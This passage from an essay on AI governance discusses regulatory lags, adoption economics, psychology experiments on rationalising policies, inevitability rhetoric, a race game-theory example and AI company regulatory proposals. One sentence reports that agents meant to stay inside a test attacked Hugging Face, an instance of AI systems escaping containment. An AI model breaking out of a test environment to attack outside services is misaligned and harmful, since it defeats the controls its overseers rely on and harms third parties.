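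Their case for regulation is less sensitive to these numbers. Companies will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage, so a government could tax its use or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the government learns more about the risks. However, the model is about adoption. Keeping AI out of hospitals would not stop a developer from using it to build more capable AI. The model also leaves out rival countries that might go ahead anyway.

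### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how much they use the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He argues that if harms appear only in real use, people learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption may be better.

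Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 each year for two years and has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4 each year. On average the first year loses 0.2, so a cautious government would refuse it. But if a year of full use shows whether the technology is harmful, people can stop using it if it is. The second year is then worth 0.7 on average, for a total gain of 0.5. If they can't stop, the second year loses another 0.2, for a total loss of 0.4. The case for adopting the technology quickly therefore depends on being able to stop using it, as Gans acknowledges.

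Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Developers can test whether a model is good at hacking before they release it, but they can't learn from a test how growing up with chatbots will affect children. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) combines the two approaches. A regulator would first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. This seems better than releasing every system at the same speed, as long as the trial is really contained. Containment can fail, as it did when agents that were supposed to be inside a test attacked Hugging Face.

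### Early rules can also lock in

An early rule may last even if it is wrong. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 is the usual example. The limit on airlines' liability, which was meant to protect a fragile industry, also stayed in place after the industry was no longer fragile. An opinion piece, *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, argues that the American environmental review law that took effect in 1970 had obvious economic costs almost from the start, but that politicians did little to improve it for decades.

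Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability, which lets people sue after harm occurs, often works better than restrictions set in advance. Liability is less useful if the harm is irreversible or too large for the company to pay for.

Another option is to write rules that expire or are easy to revise. In a comment on proposed rules for algorithmic trading, Temple Law School recommended expiry dates and pilot programmes because the technology was changing so quickly. American regulators had already tried a pilot after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of notes by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, quotes an account of the regulators' response. An existing rule would have halted all trading if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10%, but it fell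 by only 9.16%. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules that paused trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The rules ran as a pilot until December so that the Commission could adjust them.

The Commission could act within five weeks because it already existed and had the necessary powers. The international aviation commission of 1922 had similar flexibility over technical rules.

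Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard than they sound. Congress set fixed terms for both the Federal Radio Commission and the limit on nuclear liability, and neither ended on schedule. People who benefit from a rule can lobby to renew it, and opponents of a good rule can make it lapse by blocking a vote to renew it. It is probably safer to let a regulator revise technical details and require it to publish evidence of how the rules are working.

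### How far the comparison can go

Six earlier technologies are very few for testing five explanations, and they were not independent. States copied their electricity commissions from railway commissions, and Herbert Hoover oversaw both radio and aviation. Most of the cases are also American, so some apparently general patterns may be due to Congress and the American courts.

All six technologies became large and lasting, which is why historians have written so much about them. Technologies that people abandoned or restricted early are missing. In 1973, for example, American regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land, three years before Concorde began carrying passengers. Including such cases might make early control look more common, although it would be hard to tell whether the rule or the economics had stopped the technology.

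Hindsight also affects the choice of the main default. In 1922 few people would have picked advertising as the most important question about radio. The AI rows treat the safety policies that developers wrote for themselves as the main default, but historians may decide that published weights or automated research mattered more, which would change the dates.

Even with the same default, a lag depends on when the count starts and ends. Branwen's notes give estimates of more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for computer hacking. The first estimate seems to count from 2005, when such trading began to grow rapidly. Counting from 1998, when it became possible, would add seven years. The figure for hacking is even less certain. People were manipulating telephone networks by the mid-1960s, and Congress passed a computer fraud law about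 twenty years later, in 1986. The lag is thirty years only if the count continues until courts punished hackers more seriously.

Readers of the notes also disagreed about dates. One proposed a lag of 23 years for American aviation, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the Act of 1926. The table gives 12 years because it starts with the first scheduled service. For drones, one comment suggested counting from their first major military use, or from when a civilian could cheaply buy one capable of an assassination. That would suit a study of security threats, but it would give a much longer lag than counting from when drones became popular.

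Branwen concluded that AI could develop for five years or more without meaningful political control. This was a reasonable guess in 2013 and may still prove right for the American federal government. The EU was somewhat faster, as the table shows.

Tables of "typical" regulatory lags circulate online, often without sources or definitions. Such a table might list a lag of 58 years for the telephone, from Alexander Graham Bell's patent in 1876 to the creation of the FCC in 1934. But Congress had put interstate telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1910, which would make the lag 34 years. A lag is worth quoting only with both dates and an account of what the institution could do by the second.

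## Whether it helps to see a choice as a choice

People who believe that nobody can change a technology's course have little reason to build an institution to govern it. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a paper on why AI seems inevitable, points out that people often use this belief to argue that everyone should adopt AI or prepare for whatever it becomes. The case against this belief is that it helps to bring about the outcome people expect. Some outcomes depend on decisions people make while a default is still easy to change, and those who think an outcome is inevitable don't contest it or develop alternatives.

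Jedlička uses a bank run to show how a belief can make itself true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. The effect would be weaker with AI, because frightened customers can ruin a bank by themselves, but somebody still has to pay for and train each new AI model. Believing that AI is inevitable mostly removes opposition to it.

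In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner described modern societies as sleepwalking through technical change. People think of a tool as something they pick up, use and put down, and they leave its workings to engineers, so they pay little attention to how new technologies rearrange their lives. Winner preferred this picture to technological determinism because it allows that people could choose differently if they paid attention.

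Recognising a choice is clearly not enough, because the American radio reformers recognised theirs and lost. It isn't always necessary either, because the British Post Office had its power over wireless years before anyone planned to broadcast to the public. But by the time it used that power on broadcasters, one of its officials had seen America's crowded airwaves, so recognition may still matter for using a power that already exists. Psychologists have tested part of the more modest claim that recognition helps.

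### Experiments on likely and certain outcomes

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave 288 people in California one of five versions of a survey, each with a different result that experts had supposedly predicted, from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable it would be for each man to win.

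Republicans rated a Gore presidency higher when they had read that he was likely to win, and Democrats rated it lower when they had read that he was likely to lose. The results for Bush were similar, although the rise in Democrats' ratings was only marginally significant. People who supported neither party did not show this pattern, perhaps because they cared less about who won.

The predictions also showed how others would vote, which might have swayed people. So in a second study, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change could be an increase or a cut, and either very large or very small. The more likely a very large increase seemed, the less the students minded it. Likelihood made no difference to how they rated small changes. The students always preferred a cut to an increase, so a higher likelihood reduced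 their dislike of a very large increase but didn't remove it.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, compared how people respond to a restriction that is certain and one that is only likely. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Another read that this would happen if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. The first group favoured lower limits more than students who read nothing about a government plan. The second group favoured them less than those students did, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from the students who drove often.

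The researchers then asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain said using a phone in the car mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still reject the ban said it mattered more, even when the chance of rejection was small. Neither effect appeared among people who read that the ban would apply in India.

This doesn't fit neatly with the tuition study, in which an 80% chance was enough to soften people's attitudes. But every student in that study read about a possible change, so nobody knows whether those who read of an 80% chance felt better or worse about an increase than they would have with no news. If the later result holds, thinking that the matter isn't settled is enough for people to start resisting, even if they don't expect to win.

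They may also need to notice that somebody is restricting them. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when someone did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This is fairly close to what Winner calls sleepwalking.

Laurin (2018) tested the idea in three field studies, reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. The Association for Psychological Science describes them in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more positive about it than people surveyed a week earlier. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would ban it. When Laurin asked again after the law took effect, they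 gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked there before the ban. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the law took effect did not change their estimates.

In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once it had begun, even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

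### How far the results apply to AI

These studies measured what people said, mostly within days. None measured whether people joined a campaign or built an alternative, which is the evidence the argument about inevitability needs. The speed-limit study was also small, with about 25 students in each group. The wider research on rationalisation calls for caution too. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a large, unsuccessful attempt by many laboratories to repeat a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. That experiment differed from the ones above, but they draw on the same theory.

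The size of the effect also seems to depend on the issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

A law or a presidency also starts on a particular day, whereas AI spreads through many small decisions. If people need a clear starting point before they adjust, they may adjust to AI more slowly than they did to the ban on plastic bottles. But a gradual change gives them fewer chances to notice that someone is making a choice. Barnett expects that AI companions, medical advances and other benefits could build public support for further development, which would make restraint harder to propose. People would lose less under the regime he proposes, because they could keep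 using existing models.

Most of the outcomes in these experiments were government rules, so people might get used to an AI safety law as readily as they get used to AI. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy begins tend to overestimate the opposition it will eventually face. A government that expects an outcry over a new licensing system may therefore be too pessimistic, as long as the system looks certain to go ahead. But if companies still have a visible chance of getting it repealed, the speed-limit study suggests that people who dislike it will keep resisting.

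Some experiments have tested how descriptions of AI change people's views. In one with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that a positive account of AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it. But the experiment varied what people heard about AI's effects, while the argument here is about whether they think its course is fixed. A direct test would tell one group that AI's pace is beyond anyone's control and another that governments can still set it, then count how many in each group wrote to their representatives.

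### Genies, races and brakes

Leach found that witnesses and senators at the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 often took AI's development for granted. William Dally of Nvidia said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Sam Altman of OpenAI contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that Altman's comparison left out the option of not building it.

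As Dally said, nobody can recall published algorithms, so the genie metaphor fits them. But it doesn't fit future models, because a developer can still decide not to train its next one.

Leach argues that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down. But Blumenthal did not rule out governing it, as his later bill with Hawley on compulsory testing shows. His remark may also have been an ordinary political forecast, and it was correct. Leach also notices that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable but so delicate that strict rules would hold it back. A weaker version of their view is consistent, since strict American rules might slow American companies without stopping AI elsewhere.

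Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* warns that AI companies benefit when their products seem inevitable, because they make money when people adopt them. But their critics sometimes talk this way too. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic thinking in the investor Marc Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against the power of large AI companies. Andreessen treats progress through free markets as the only route to prosperity. The two institutes do say what would change the outcome they predict. The first expects disaster unless governments cooperate on an unprecedented scale, and the second assumes that AI will reinforce existing hierarchies unless people dismantle them.

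Talk of a race also makes AI seem inevitable, by suggesting that if one country stops developing it, its rival will build it first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that such talk partly reflected real competition for researchers and for national leadership. But they warned that it could make other options harder to discuss, and could start or speed up a race in which developers neglect safety.

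Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still built around a thousand new long-range missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force.

By 2026, more influential people were describing AI's course as a choice. On 13 July that year, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, reports that the signatories think AI could cause an economic change larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They want governments and industry to start building institutions that can steer AI towards assisting people instead of replacing them.

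People can see that there is a choice and still disagree about which option to prefer. When Amodei called in September for companies to pace their progress, Altman said he agreed, and Wiblin describes the companies as begging for more time. But President Trump vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, which suggests that he thinks the government could slow AI down and doesn't want it to.

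### Polls on pace and regulation

Most Americans seem to want more control over AI than they have. Wiblin cites a poll in which 67% said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, but he doesn't name the pollster. He also says four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, which matches a figure Gallup published in 2025.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Of these, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and only 16% supported overriding state AI laws. The institute is an advocacy group, and it required people to choose between two approaches, which can make opinions look firmer than they are.

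University pollsters have also found concern about AI. After the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them.

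Public concern has been high for years without producing binding federal rules. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause in AI development, but the developers did not pause. Such polls measure what people want, and someone can want slower progress while believing that nobody can bring it about. Pollsters could ask about that belief separately.

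### When everyone sees the choice

Two governments may understand that they would be better off holding back and still fail to do so. The Baruch Plan failed even though both sides knew what was at stake. An invented example shows why this happens and how a shared belief about danger can change the problem.

Two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them. In the first row, AI carries no risk of disaster. In the second, any race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that lowers the value by 10 for each country, whichever is ahead.

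| | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% risk of disaster | 3 | 2.6 | −1 | −0.1 |

Without the risk, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. Knowing this doesn't help them. With a 10% risk, a country that races alone gets 2.6, less than the 3 it would get if both held back, but it still does better to race if its rival is racing. Each country would therefore keep an agreement as long as it was confident that the other was keeping it too, which makes inspection very valuable.

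In this example the change happens at a risk of about 7%. If one government thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 2%, the second will still want to race. Both therefore have to recognise the danger to themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence for this kind of reason, and that the room for cooperation grows as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI. It acknowledges that concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy.

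### When a few people see it first

Those who recognise a choice early may settle it in their own favour, as Insull did with electricity. Görgen thinks this is happening with AI. "We Must Act Now" calls for institutions without explaining who should control them, and its signatories include executives and co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies published designs of their own:

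- Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing and a power to block releases, modelled on the American aviation regulator.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that the industry would fund, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first.
- Altman proposed an international forum led by Washington, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

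Each of these men chose which questions his proposal would answer. That doesn't necessarily make a company's proposal bad for the public, and Amodei's would let a regulator stop his own company's products. Görgen also notes that institutions built in Washington might leave most countries living with decisions they had no part in. China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization that July, so other governments had also seen a chance to shape how AI is governed.

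The companies already know about the choice, so keeping quiet about it would not help. It might help if more people noticed it while they can still organise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The risk of human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. This is a problem for anyone who thinks extinction is the main danger, because a campaign about jobs may produce laws about jobs rather than extinction. Party politics may also be an obstacle. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

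### When competition seems to leave no choice

A company may understand the dangers and still think that slowing down would only send its customers to a rival. This is often true for a single company, but a legislature can bind all the companies in its country at once. Competition between countries is harder to deal with.

Even so, countries don't build everything that might give them an advantage. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that people have slowed or barely pursued despite their apparent value, including human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and vaccines against strep A. Restraint can also do harm. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, and the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

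Grace's most relevant example is the genetic modification of people. It might make a country more competitive, but hardly any country has pursued it, even without a worldwide agreement not to. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

These cases refute the claim that competition always prevents restraint. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace was looking for examples of it. Many of the technologies on her list were also expected to bring smaller benefits than AI, or to bring them much later. A country that modified embryos today would wait twenty years for them to become adults, while an AI developer can earn money from a new model within weeks.

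Grace also cites the early genetic engineers. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. The next year biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. But many of these biologists worked in universities on public grants, which governments could withdraw from anyone who broke the rules. Frontier AI developers depend on private investors who expect a return, so a voluntary pause would cost them much more than it cost the biologists.
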